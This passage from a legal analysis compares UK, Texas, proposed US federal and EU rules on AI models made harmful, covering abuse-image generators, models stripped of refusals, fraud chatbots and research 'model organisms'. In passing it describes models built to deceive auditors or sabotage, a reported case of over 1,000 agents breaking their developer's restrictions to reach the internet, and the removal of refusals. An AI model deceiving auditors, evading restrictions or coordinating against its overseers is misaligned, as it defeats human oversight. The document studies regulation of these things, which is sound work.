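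The press release names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as likely testers. A government memorandum published by UK Parliament describes them as organisations with a "legitimate need" to test or investigate. The original plan covered only child abuse material, but Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the government widened it to include models that give advice on grooming and models that produce extreme pornography or intimate images of people who haven't consented.

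The regulations will set most of the conditions. They can let the minister vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees to recover the cost of the scheme, and fine testers who break the rules. In the Lords debate the government promised "rigorous conditions". It also said it would bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards against leaks and protect the wellbeing of the researchers, who may have to look at what the models produce.

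Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but a tester has a defence only once the minister has made the regulations and authorised that tester.

The scope of "testing" is also unclear. The factsheet refers to letting organisations possess these generators, which would allow the IWF to examine one it had found. But a developer may want to fine-tune a copy of its own model to see what offenders could turn it into, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss for other dangers. Here, that would mean making a generator as well as possessing one. The Act covers activities "in connection with" testing, which may be wide enough to include this, and the regulations could settle the question.

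If the models in cases A and B were built to generate child sexual abuse images, the laboratory in case A would need an authorisation or a convincing crime-prevention argument before it trained anything. The laboratory in case B would find it much harder to defend itself, because it is hard to see how posting the weights for anyone to download could count as testing. Few people would object to that result, since publication would give offenders a finished tool.

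Licensing suits this subject fairly well because only a small number of organisations need to do the work, and a leaked model could harm real children. It mainly disadvantages researchers whom the minister doesn't authorise, who may include those most critical of the companies or the government.

### Whether the offence is in force

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but many of its provisions start later. Under section 255, the Secretary of State chooses the day section 72 begins. Northern Ireland's Department of Justice and the Scottish ministers choose the dates for sections 73 and 74.

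The official text still marked all three as "prospective" in August 2026, meaning they had not yet come into force. The first set of provisions had started on 29 June, and DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) listed reforms on sexual offending among those still to come. The offences of possessing or publishing certain kinds of violent and incest-themed pornography then took effect on 6 November, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026). It is unclear whether section 72 has also come into force.

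Prosecutors therefore could not have charged anyone under section 46A by August, and any case brought since would still be at an early stage. Until the offence comes into force, they must rely on older laws against the images themselves.

### A model altered to allow adult content

Suppose a hobbyist downloads an open-weight image model that draws nudes badly, fine-tunes it on lawful adult pornography and posts the result. The original model could already draw children because its training data included ordinary photographs of them. The altered model can produce illegal images if a user asks, although the hobbyist made it for adult content. Did the hobbyist adapt it "for use for" creating abuse images?

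Those words probably don't cover everything that can produce such images. If they did, the hobbyist would be guilty, but so would many developers of general image models. Section 111 of the Act lets authorised people investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool for creating prohibited material, and separately lets them test whether the tool may be used to create it. Parliament is unlikely to have listed both if they meant the same thing.

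The government's explanation also favours the hobbyist. Its factsheet says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models specifically to create abuse material. But the Act does not contain this assurance. A court starts from the words of the statute and is unlikely to give much weight to a factsheet published after the Act had passed.

So the hobbyist is probably not guilty on these facts. But if the training set included sexualised pictures of children, or the hobbyist advertised the model on a forum where offenders meet, a jury could easily infer the forbidden purpose. The section also doesn't require this purpose to be the only or main one. A maker who mostly wanted adult images but deliberately served a few customers who wanted sexual images of children could well be guilty.

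The case is hardest if the hobbyist learns after a month that some users are producing abuse images and leaves the model online. On the purpose reading, this still isn't an offence under section 46A, however badly the hobbyist has behaved. The hobbyist had finished adapting the model before learning of the misuse, and knowing about misuse is different from adapting a model for it. If the hobbyist then released an improved version, the prosecutor could argue that the second adaptation had a different purpose from the first.

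The same reading produces an odd result for users. A man who downloads the hobbyist's model to make abuse images doesn't possess an illegal generator, since nobody adapted it for that purpose. He commits an offence once he makes an image or adapts the model further. But if someone else had made an identical file for offenders, possessing that copy would be a crime from the start. The police would have to look for messages, training data and advertisements to tell the two files apart.

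Parliament handled fake intimate images of adults differently. Section 99 makes it an offence to make or supply a tool for generating them, with a maximum of three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use. The defendant has a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using it to create such images without consent. Section 99 has been in force since 29 June 2026, and in October the Home Office published police guidance on it, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The European Union also bans such "nudification" apps.

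The hobbyist may therefore be in more danger from section 99 than section 72. A model that draws convincing nudes can often be used to fake a nude of a real person, and a jury may not believe that someone who posted it without safeguards had taken all reasonable steps. The prosecutor would still have to show that a reasonable person would see the model as a tool for faking images of real people, which is harder if the hobbyist presented it as a way to draw imaginary adults.

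Parliament could have put the same two tests in section 46A. The reasonable-person test would have made it easier to convict someone who implausibly claimed an innocent purpose. The defence would have given careful developers firmer protection than a factsheet does. But neither would oblige the maker of a general image model to add safeguards, which is closer to what the IWF wants. In a poll published alongside its March 2026 report, 82% of British adults said that the government must ensure "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. Section 72 doesn't do that, because it doesn't cover makers who are careless about what a model produces but didn't make it to produce child sexual abuse images.

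## American law and bills: intent, traits and permission to publish

Britain's section 72 deals with one kind of harm, while American legislators have mostly tried to deal with many at once. They disagree about what a law should focus on. The Texas law is based on what the developer intended, while a Senate bill is based on what the system can do, regardless of intent. Other proposals would have the government examine the most powerful models before companies release them, or stop dangerous ones afterwards, but only the Texas law is in force.

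### Intent: the Texas Act

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its prohibitions appear in the state's business code as the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025). They apply to developing a system as well as deploying it, so a violation doesn't require a victim. Violations carry civil penalties but no prison sentences. The prohibitions on social scoring and biometric identification bind only government bodies. The rest also cover private developers, but the required state of mind varies among them.

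| What the system is meant to do | State of mind | Acts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes | Intentional aim | Developing, deploying |
| Impair people's constitutional rights | Sole intent | Developing, deploying |
| Discriminate unlawfully | Intent | Developing, deploying |
| Produce child sexual abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes | Sole intent | Developing, distributing |
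| Hold sexual text conversations while imitating a child | Intentional development or distribution | Developing, distributing |

The ban on encouraging crime comes closest to a general rule against harmfully disposed models, but it doesn't fit the fraud seller in E well. A model tuned for fraud deceives its victims rather than encouraging them to commit crimes. The customers do commit crimes, but most had decided to before they bought the model, and the seller could argue that helping them isn't encouraging them. The state would answer that advertising a product for fraud encourages fraud. The state's reading is probably the better one, but the legislature could have avoided the argument by adding the word "assisting", which it used in the ban on sexual images.

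The words "sole intent" are a bigger weakness. Someone who tunes an image model to produce both child abuse images and lawful adult pornography has two intentions, so the ban on such models doesn't seem to apply. In Britain the same person could well be guilty under section 72 once it is in force. A court would probably reject a Texan seller's claim that his only intent was to make money, since money is his reason for producing the images and not something else he meant the model to produce. But a developer has a good defence if he can point to one plausible lawful use for his model, and nearly every image generator has such a use.

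The ban on sexual conversations doesn't include the word "sole", and it may go further than the legislature expected. A stripped model like the one in C may well play a child in a sexual conversation if asked. The hobbyist intentionally distributed the model, but may never have considered this use. Whether the hobbyist has broken the law depends on whether "intentionally" applies only to distributing the model or also to what the model does. The second reading seems fairer, because the first would cover the developer of any chatbot that a user could trick. A hobbyist who advertised the role-play would break the law on either reading.

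### Complaints, cures and penalties in Texas

Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act. When a consumer complains through the attorney general's website, the attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose, training data, outputs and safeguards. This could produce useful evidence of intent, but only if someone complains. The customers in E won't complain, and a pensioner who loses money to a phishing email can't tell which model wrote it.

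Before suing, the attorney general must notify the developer in writing and wait 60 days. The attorney general cannot sue if the developer fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat. This is reasonable for a company that has given its chatbot a badly written instruction, but it is hard to see how anyone could cure the release of a model's weights once strangers have copies. The Act sets a higher penalty for violations that a court finds "uncurable", but it doesn't define the word, and the notice period applies to these violations too. The seller in E would therefore have 60 days to close his shop and reopen it under another name.

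The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation that the developer didn't cure and $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncurable one. A continuing violation costs another $2,000 to $40,000 a day. These sums would be significant for a small seller, since even the lowest penalty for an uncurable violation is nearly three times the $28,325 that researchers traced to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses. They would have little effect on a large AI company unless the daily penalties ran for a long time.

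The Act also protects defendants who find a violation themselves, including through red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Without this protection, a company that tested its product thoroughly would be collecting evidence against itself. But the protection suits accidental faults better than model organisms, because the laboratory in A can't really be said to discover a fault that it trained into the model on purpose.

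The laboratory in A is safe for a different reason. The attorney general can't seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. A court could still order the work to stop, because the Act limits only actions for penalties. The Act doesn't define "deployed". Running a model in a sealed experiment probably doesn't count, but publishing its weights, as in B, might.

The laboratory in B would then have to rely on its intent. This is easy if the model only flatters people, and a little harder if researchers have trained a model on reckless medical advice and it tells people to hurt themselves. They meant the model to give bad advice, but they didn't aim to get anyone to follow it. The ban seems to be about that second aim, so the laboratory would probably win.

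The hobbyist in C and the firm in D are even less likely to be liable. Neither aims to encourage crime, and the Act says that a defendant doesn't become liable just because "another person" uses the system in a prohibited way. So the Texas law might punish the seller in E, fairly lightly, but would do almost nothing about a capable model that anyone can download and that refuses no requests. A legislature concerned mainly with blame may accept that result.

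### Traits: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, in September 2026. It has not become law. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill has two definitions of superintelligence. One is a system that outperforms people at most mental tasks, and the other is a system that can plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power.

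A separate ban would cover systems that fall well short of this. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them identify five:

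- automating or greatly accelerating AI research
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions.

The sixth may be subverting shutdown commands. The sponsors gave that as an example of a dangerous ability about three weeks before they introduced the bill, in a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

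Most of these traits are capabilities, so it matters little whether anyone has changed the model to make it harmful. GLM-5.3 can write working exploits with or without its refusals. If that counts as being able to hack into computers, the bill would ban Z.ai's original model along with the stripped copies in C and D, and anyone with any of these files on a laptop would possess a forbidden system. Removing the refusals would then make no legal difference. That is strange if the aim is to discourage people from removing them, but less so given how easily Anthropic's researchers got past the original's safeguards.

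Deception is harder to classify. Any model that can write a convincing villain can deceive people, but far fewer models tend to. If the bill refers to the ability, it covers almost every chatbot in use. If it refers to the tendency, a court would have to set a threshold for when a model "displays" the trait.

### Whether a model organism would be illegal

On either reading, the ban would cover many model organisms. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus attacked other organisations' systems in simulation. The AuditBench models deny their own behaviour when an auditor asks about it, which is deception even when the behaviour is as minor as excessive enthusiasm. The laboratory in A would have developed and possessed a forbidden system, and a charity that paid for the work would have funded one. In B, every university that downloaded the weights would also possess one. Their reasons would not matter, because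 the ban depends on the system's traits.

The researchers' one decent argument would be that a trait has to be something that "could lead to" superintelligence, and a small model that lies about its enthusiasm is not a step towards that. A court might use that phrase to limit the list of traits, but it might equally decide that Congress had settled the matter by listing them. Few researchers would want to risk a trial with the outcome so uncertain.

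Sanders and Casar would be better off exempting research from their ban. Neither the September press release nor the sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions such an exemption. Both say that a new government department would monitor AI systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of any it found. The department would need reliable tests for this, and checking those tests requires models with known faults, such as Anthropic's saboteurs. A ban without a research exemption could therefore make the department's job harder.

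Reason reports that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This makes little difference to researchers who build a deceptive model, since they know what they have built, but it matters more to ordinary developers. Researchers have widely publicised that fine-tuning on bad data can produce a deceptive model, so a company that ignored warning signs in its data might struggle to show that it hadn't knowingly taken the risk.

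The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and say that companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The seller in E could face up to 20 years for a chatbot that deceives people in conversation. The bill could therefore set the same maximum for a clumsy romance-scam bot as for a system that helps design a biological weapon, though a judge could sentence the two differently. If the model only drafts emails for a criminal to send, the seller could argue that the criminal, not the model, deceives people.

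### The argument over the ban

The best argument for a law based on traits is that the worst recent incidents involved no bad intent. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes an incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The Office also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their models hacked into other companies' systems. A law like the Texas one would barely apply to any of this, because nobody intended to encourage a crime.

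The sponsors also distrust voluntary promises. They quote past commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology became too dangerous, and say that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to honour them. Casar told reporters that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes statements supporting the sponsors from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

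Reason makes the strongest criticism of the wording. The bill's sponsors say in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", two of the traits the bill forbids. By their account, then, the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' current models. Someone who wants a pause might not mind, but this is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance, reported by Roll Call, that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, since the precursor ban applies permanently to systems of any size.

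Other critics object to the whole approach. Daniel Castro, president of the technology-policy think tank ITIF, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would give up lower costs and medical breakthroughs (ITIF, 2026). His argument is against banning superintelligence and has little bearing on whether anyone should be free to build a model that deceives people. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants stronger safeguards, praised the sponsors but asked for something "more measured".

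The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is harder to dismiss as a defender of the industry, because he has called for an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a response to the first announcement, Marcus (2026) calls a permanent ban by one country too broad and says the proposal is naive about how hard it is to measure AI abilities. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, under which companies could build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control them. That wording also has an advantage for model organisms, because a laboratory could describe its precautions to the authority and wouldn't need to prove that its deliberately faulty model had no faults. It would still have to persuade the authority that precautions are enough when the model is meant to be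 misaligned.

Fortune considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Casar has since said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress. If that bill left out deception and hacking, it would not cover most model organisms or most of the models in C, D and E.

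### Permission to release

The remaining proposals focus on the companies that build the most powerful models. They differ in how much say the government would have before a release.

Besides its ban on traits, S. 5493 would pause work on what it calls advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. Roll Call reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

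Stan reports that the sponsors' detailed summary defines advanced AI as a system trained with 10^25 or more operations, a measure of the total arithmetic involved. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24.

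That is below the threshold, so the pause would not cover AuditBench's 56 models, all built on Llama 3.3, even if the ban on traits did. For larger models, the result depends heavily on whether the count includes the original developer's training. If it does, a hobbyist who spends an evening stripping the safeguards from a very large model has produced an advanced AI system and needs a charter. If it includes only the hobbyist's own training, nobody who fine-tunes a model with little compute will need one.

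Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have discussed a narrower proposal, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

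On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations) AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require leading developers to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work. Outsiders would check what the companies had done. The government could impose civil penalties and would have "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. As described, the bill is closer to supervising companies than to licensing each release.

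Some campaigners want more than that. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for government standards and mandatory, independent audits. They also asked for more examination of models, "both internally and externally", before companies deploy them (ARI, 2026).

If running a model inside the company counts as deployment, such a rule could affect the laboratory in A. An evaluator would then be checking the safety of a model that its makers had trained to be unsafe. Hacker-Opus was useful because it was unsafe, so it would fail any sensible test of fitness for release. The evaluator would need to judge the experiment instead, by checking what the model could access and who could copy it.

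The proposals also differ on state law. The SAFE AI Act would set a minimum that states could exceed, as the campaigners want, while the Senate draft would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the Senate draft might remove some of the Texas prohibitions without replacing them, because a duty to prevent catastrophes doesn't obviously cover a small model that encourages suicide.

None of these schemes targets the people in C, D and E. The hobbyist is not a leading developer, and the firm and the fraud seller mostly work with models that someone else has published. The schemes would affect them indirectly, by influencing which models are available to alter. That may still be useful, since most of the danger from a stripped GLM-5.3 comes from the publication of the original.

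### Open weights and later fine-tuning

An emergency power to stop a dangerous model works well if the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off, but it works badly on an open-weight model because nobody can recall the copies. The main argument for requiring permission is that the government can have real control over open weights only if it decides before they are published.

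The main argument against requiring permission to publish is that permission could become very hard to get. Regulators will be blamed if they approve a dangerous release, but they will rarely hear from the clinics and universities that would have used a harmless one they turned down. Companies that sell access to closed models would also gain if the law left them with fewer open competitors, so their warnings deserve some suspicion.

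The benefit of refusing permission might also be short-lived. Open models are not far behind closed ones at computer attacks, and GLM-5.3 comes from a Chinese company. An American rule could keep an American developer's weights private without preventing a comparable foreign release a few months later. Roll Call reports that people in the technology industry have raised a similar objection to a pause without an international agreement. The delay could still help if software companies used it to repair the flaws that the next model would find.

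Any scheme must also settle whether a developer is responsible for what others later do to its model. Under Texas law, the developer largely isn't, since a defendant isn't liable for another person's prohibited use. Sanders and Casar's original proposal, by contrast, defined superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. A developer could break that rule by publishing a model that shows none of those abilities until someone changes it. The duty of care in the Senate talks might fall between these two approaches, because courts applying such a duty usually ask what a careful company would have foreseen. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office doesn't mention later fine-tuning or open weights in its announcement of the SAFE AI Act, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

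A foreseeability test would be demanding for developers. Heretic's creator says he removed Gemma 4's refusals almost as soon as the model came out, so no developer can now claim to be surprised when this happens. If developers were liable for every foreseeable change, the law would disregard a model's trained refusals, and a company could safely publish only models too weak to do serious harm. That rule would reflect the risk fairly accurately. It would also make a developer liable for crimes committed by strangers who had deliberately removed its safeguards, which seems harsh if the model added little to what those strangers could already get.

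A more moderate rule would require the developer to test the worst version of its model that others could reasonably make, and would hold it responsible if it skipped the test or ignored the result. OpenAI ran such a test voluntarily before it published gpt-oss. But the developer has to build a harmfully disposed model to run the test. If that model turned out to give real help with a biological weapon, the developer would learn that it shouldn't publish the original, but it might also have committed a crime under S. 5493 as reported by running the test.

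## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is already law, and it applies to anyone who supplies AI to the European market, wherever they are based. It is mainly a product-safety law, so most of its duties begin when somebody offers a system or model to others. Making a harmfully disposed model without offering it to others therefore usually doesn't breach the Act, though national criminal law may apply.

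The Act puts different duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model and places it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system, unless the use is private and outside their work. These definitions leave out some people who make or use harmful models.

### The banned practices

Article 5 of the Act bans the practices that the EU considers unacceptable. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that manipulate or exploit people, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) explains. The manipulation ban covers systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm.

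This fits some versions of E well. A chatbot tuned for romance scams deceives people into sending money they would otherwise have kept, so selling it in the EU would be illegal even before anyone lost money. The seller of a model that only drafts phishing emails could again blame the criminal who sends them. The ban doesn't cover the stripped model in C and D, because that model gives its users what they ask for and doesn't manipulate them.

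A newer ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) from the European Commission, the EU's executive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. "Nudification" apps are the main example. The regulation also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

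Nobody may place such a system on the market or put it into service, and deployers may not use one to create this material. But the ban doesn't cover development. The legislators wrote in the preamble that providers should remain free to develop the technical ability to generate images. Someone who builds a generator of abuse images but never uses or supplies it therefore doesn't break the AI Act. In Britain, section 72 will make building one a crime once it takes effect.

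A supplier breaks the rule if the system is intended to generate the forbidden material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". The preamble gives refusal training and output filters as examples of safeguards.

This second test is stricter than the British one. A hobbyist who tunes an image model on lawful adult pornography is probably not guilty under section 72, because he had no forbidden purpose. The European rule requires no such purpose, so supplying his system can be a breach if it readily produces abuse images and he has removed its safeguards or never added any.

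He might still escape the ban for two reasons. First, the Act defines market supply as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", even if free of charge, and posting a model as a hobby may not qualify. Second, the ban applies to AI systems. Under the Act, a bare file of weights is a model, and it becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. But the legislators evidently expected the ban to affect some open releases, because the preamble mentions them when discussing which corrective measures are reasonable.

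It is also unclear how the ban applies to a developer who publishes the weights of an image model with good safeguards that others can remove. Editing the weights sounds like a significant technical modification, but a regulator could argue that it isn't if a free program can do it with one command. The Commission could settle this in its guidelines on the ban. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

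The rule on use is narrower. A business that generates a forbidden image by accident doesn't break it. Neither does a teenager who uses somebody else's app at home to fake a nude picture of a classmate, because the teenager isn't a deployer. Prosecutors have to handle that case under criminal law, which the amendment leaves them free to do.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include the ban, and the Council and Parliament each added a version later. In comments published by the Council, Ireland supported a ban, while Finland opposed adding any new prohibitions because they could delay the rest of the amendment.

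Campaigners also disagreed about the ban. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) supports it because existing rules mainly address how such content spreads on platforms. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) objects that legislators rushed it and that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. The objection about exports seems right. The AI Act does not stop a company in Europe from selling a nudification app only to customers elsewhere, while the British offence also covers what British companies do abroad.

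### When altering a model makes someone its provider

Most harmfully disposed models are altered versions of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

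The Act doesn't specify when someone who alters a model becomes the provider of the altered version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat that person as a provider only if the alteration significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The indicator of such a change is whether the alteration used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

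Training Llama 3.3 70B took roughly 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of which is 2.1 × 10^24. Suppose the hobbyist in C fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, which is a generous amount for removing refusals. The same formula as for the original training gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^18.

The hobbyist would need 500,000 times as much computing to reach the threshold. The number of weights appears in both calculations and cancels out, so only the amount of text matters. Anyone who fine-tunes this whole model would have to use about 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion, to become its provider. Abliteration also falls far below the threshold, since it involves no retraining.

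A modifier who can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took uses a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model poses a systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. Llama 3.3 falls below the systemic-risk threshold, so the hobbyist's limit would be about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, nearly 8,000 times what the fine-tuning took.

The Commission sensibly used a fraction, since training a large model on a given text takes more computing than training a small one, and a single fixed limit would therefore treat people who alter large models more harshly. The Commission also accepts that few modifications currently meet the test, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

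The amount of computing used to alter a model is a poor measure of how much its disposition changes. An alteration that uses a third of the original computing will very likely change the model a good deal, but so can one that uses very little, such as Lermen and colleagues' removal of refusals or Betley and colleagues' training on insecure code. A firm that spent months teaching a model Portuguese could come closer to counting as a provider than either team.

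Even if the hobbyist did become a provider, they would have few duties under the Act. The duties cover only the modification, and a model released free under an open-source licence is exempt from most of the documentation unless it poses a systemic risk. The hobbyist would have to adopt a copyright policy and summarise the data used for fine-tuning, but would not have to restore the model's refusals. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the hobbyist would also have to reduce the altered model's risks, which seems hard to do without restoring some of the safeguards.

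### Other ways to reach a stripped model

The one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines aren't binding, so the Commission could argue that an alteration made a significant difference even if it took little computing. Stripping hardly changes what a model can do, so the only plausible ground for this argument is "systemic risk". That might work against someone who strips one of the most powerful models, but not against someone who strips Llama 3.3, which isn't presumed to pose such a risk. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes later Commission guidance under which responsibility may depend on both the level of modification and who controls the resulting system. This suggests that the amount of computing need not be the only test.

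The original developer is a more promising target. The Commission makes large-scale modifiers responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such big changes will affect systemic risk. The same reasoning implies that the provider should foresee small, routine changes such as removing refusals. A developer that publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model should therefore account for the removal of refusals when it assesses the risks. Open-source developers are not exempt from that duty. For a model like GLM-5.3, which is dangerous even with its refusals intact, the developer seems the right party to bear the burden.

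A foreign developer can avoid the burden by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution and use. If a firm then builds the model into a system and sells it in the EU, the Commission considers the firm the model's provider, however little it changed the model. The firm in D could therefore acquire a developer's full duties, though the hobbyist in C, who only reposts the weights, probably wouldn't.

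The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model from the market, but a recall comes too late for open weights. The Commission might instead change the thresholds. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that a review of compute thresholds was on the Commission's list for the year, although the review may cover the 10^25 figure and not the one-third rule. Lowering the fraction wouldn't help much, because a threshold low enough to include the hobbyist's 10 million tokens would also include nearly every small business that fine-tunes a model. A test based on whether someone had deliberately removed safeguards would separate the hobbyist from those businesses much better.

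### Research models

The Act has two exemptions for research, and the 2026 amendment left both unchanged. Article 2(6) covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. This second exemption doesn't require a scientific purpose, so a company can rely on it when testing a product. But it excludes testing in real-world conditions, so a laboratory that tested a saboteur model on real customers would lose the exemption.

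The laboratory in A is therefore exempt, perhaps on both grounds, although a company that trains a faulty model to improve its own product audits might struggle to show that science was its only purpose. The laboratory needs no permission, unlike a British tester who wants to rely on section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

The laboratory is less certain to be exempt if it publishes the weights, as in B. The European Commission counts uploading a general-purpose model to a public repository as placing it on the market, so the exemption for work before release no longer applies. The exemption for scientific research may still apply, because the laboratory has no other purpose. But anyone can download the model and use it for something else, so a court might doubt that it is in service solely for research.

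The laboratory could strengthen its case by publishing the model under a licence that allows only research. But the Commission doesn't regard such a licence as open-source, so if the research exemption did not apply, the laboratory would also not qualify for the lighter duties of open-source providers.

In practice, the laboratory in B will seldom have any obligations either way, because it has usually fine-tuned somebody else's model. AuditBench used 40,000 invented documents, each of which would have had to be about 125 million tokens long for its researchers to become providers under the one-third test. The Commission also seems not to have wanted to regulate academic models. When it chose the threshold for calling a model general-purpose, it excluded examples that non-commercial groups had trained only for research, because it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should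 cover.

The rules are different if the research model generates abuse images. The ban on child sexual abuse material makes an exception where national law provides a defence, and the preamble mentions red-teaming to check whether a system complies. This exception would help someone who tests a finished system, but probably not someone who posts a generator for anyone to download. There is no matching exception for intimate images of adults, but testers don't need one if they use pictures of volunteers who have consented.

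### Who enforces the Act

The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office is solely responsible for general-purpose models. Under the amendment, it also supervises most AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products are safe and lawful, handle most of the rest. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the Act for the EU's own institutions (DLA Piper, 2025).

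The firm in D and the seller in E usually build on somebody else's model, so they would normally answer to a national authority. The AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, as CADE reports, and expects to use its formal powers when cooperation fails. This approach may work with Google or Z.ai, but it won't work against a seller who uses an invented name.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that breaking the new ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to the older bans in Article 5, including the one on manipulation. For small businesses, the limit is the lower of the two figures. If the seller in E had a yearly turnover of $28,325, the amount researchers traced to WormGPT, the largest possible fine would be just under $2,000. The minimum penalty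 in Texas for a violation that can't be cured is $80,000.

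## Precedents from hacking tools and dangerous pathogens

Legislators regulated dangerous things with good uses long before anyone modified an AI model to stop it from refusing harmful requests. Security testers need programs that break into computers, and vaccine researchers need live viruses. Whether someone is guilty of a crime involving a hacking tool depends mostly on what they meant to do with it or expected others to do with it, while someone who keeps a dangerous virus may also need the government's permission, however good their intentions.

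### What the hacking-tool laws forbid

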